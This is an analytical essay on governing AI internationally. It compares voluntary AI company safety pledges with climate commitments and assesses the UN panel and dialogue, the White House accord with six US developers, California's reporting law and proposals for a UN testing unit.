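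AI pledges are much harder to check than climate pledges. Countries state most of their climate targets in tonnes of greenhouse gases, so the UN can add them up and estimate how much the world will warm. Outsiders can also check a country that stops reporting. The United States failed to report its emissions in 2025, but a Norwegian researcher told Carbon Brief that independent groups could still get close to the official carbon dioxide figures from energy data. AI companies' thresholds have no common unit, and if a company stopped publishing its test results, nobody outside could reconstruct them.

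Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish detailed safety information until weeks later. *Time* reported that 60 British politicians accused the company that August of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them, and no one was responsible for deciding who was right.

Companies can also loosen their promises, whereas members of the Paris Agreement are supposed to make each new target stronger than the last. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax some requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, since a company that holds back alone may lose customers without making anyone safer. But if every company reserves the same right, the least careful developer can lead all the others to weaken their promises.

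The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, deals with some of these weaknesses. It is voluntary, but on 3 December the White House announced deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

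Outside auditors could see evidence that the UN panel cannot, and shared standards would make the companies easier to compare. But the companies are due to hire the auditors a month before the standards are ready. They will also choose their own auditors, whereas the UN climate secretariat picks the experts who review countries' reports. All six companies are American, so the accord gives them no assurance that Chinese developers will show the same restraint.

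The best argument for voluntary promises is that governments can later turn them into law. California's law on reporting AI incidents also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, much as companies promised to do in Seoul. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. But the law lets each company decide most of what its framework contains, so a company can avoid a fine by promising little. There is no good evidence yet on whether the promises work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found more than 40 kinds of tool for governing AI, from laws to codes of ethics, and concluded that these tools rarely measured real-world effects.

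### Many bodies, and who chooses among them

Governments discuss the findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which will hold its second meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report*. Guterres said in November that the Dialogue gave every country a voice in governing AI and that countries should use it to agree on common ways to evaluate risks, Xinhua reported. By one UN count, 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the other main discussions of AI governance.

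The 22 countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian declaration in September wanted the UN to go beyond discussion and explore creating an institution that could help with verification. Trump, who rejected any such scheme, signed the voluntary accord with American companies the following week. In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' appeals but wanted every country to license AI companies and shut unsafe ones out of its market. Governments could do that without waiting for a global agreement.

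Events since 2024 have largely matched the Carnegie Endowment's prediction of a regime complex. The UN hosts a panel and a dialogue, the EU has a binding law, standards bodies write technical rules, and British and American government institutes test models by agreement with the companies. Supporters point out that each body can admit only the members it needs. A few allies can share test results they would not give to all 193 UN members, and the UN can still include countries left out of that smaller group.

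The Carnegie Endowment also warned of "forum shopping", in which countries take each question to whichever body suits them or create a rival one. Powerful states have the most freedom to do this. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, argues that the important decisions are increasingly being made in deals between the leading companies and their home governments. After the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best model offline in June 2026, it first allowed about a hundred American institutions to use the model again. Other countries had no part in that decision.

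This is a serious objection, but a single global body would probably not have prevented it. The United States could have refused to join, as it refused to support the UN panel, or blocked decisions that needed consensus, as oil producers do in the climate talks. Having several bodies at least let 117 countries appoint the panel over American objections. Overlapping institutions are therefore the most likely outcome, though countries without large AI companies may get a voice in the discussions but very little control over the technology.

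Accascina proposes a small UN testing unit. He thinks companies might give it the access they already give to the British and American institutes, because a UN evaluation would help them win trust in other markets. He points out that the IAEA also seemed politically impossible four years before it opened. But the early IAEA did not inspect the superpowers' weapons plants, whereas this unit would have to examine the most valuable products of American and Chinese companies.

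Connecting the bodies that already exist would be easier. Developers already have to report serious incidents to the European Commission, and auditors of the six American companies should soon be able to see some of the companies' internal controls. If governments passed these incident reports and audit findings to the UN panel, with trade secrets removed, the panel would rely less on what companies choose to publish. Its current mandate is to assess existing research and gives it no right to demand such information.
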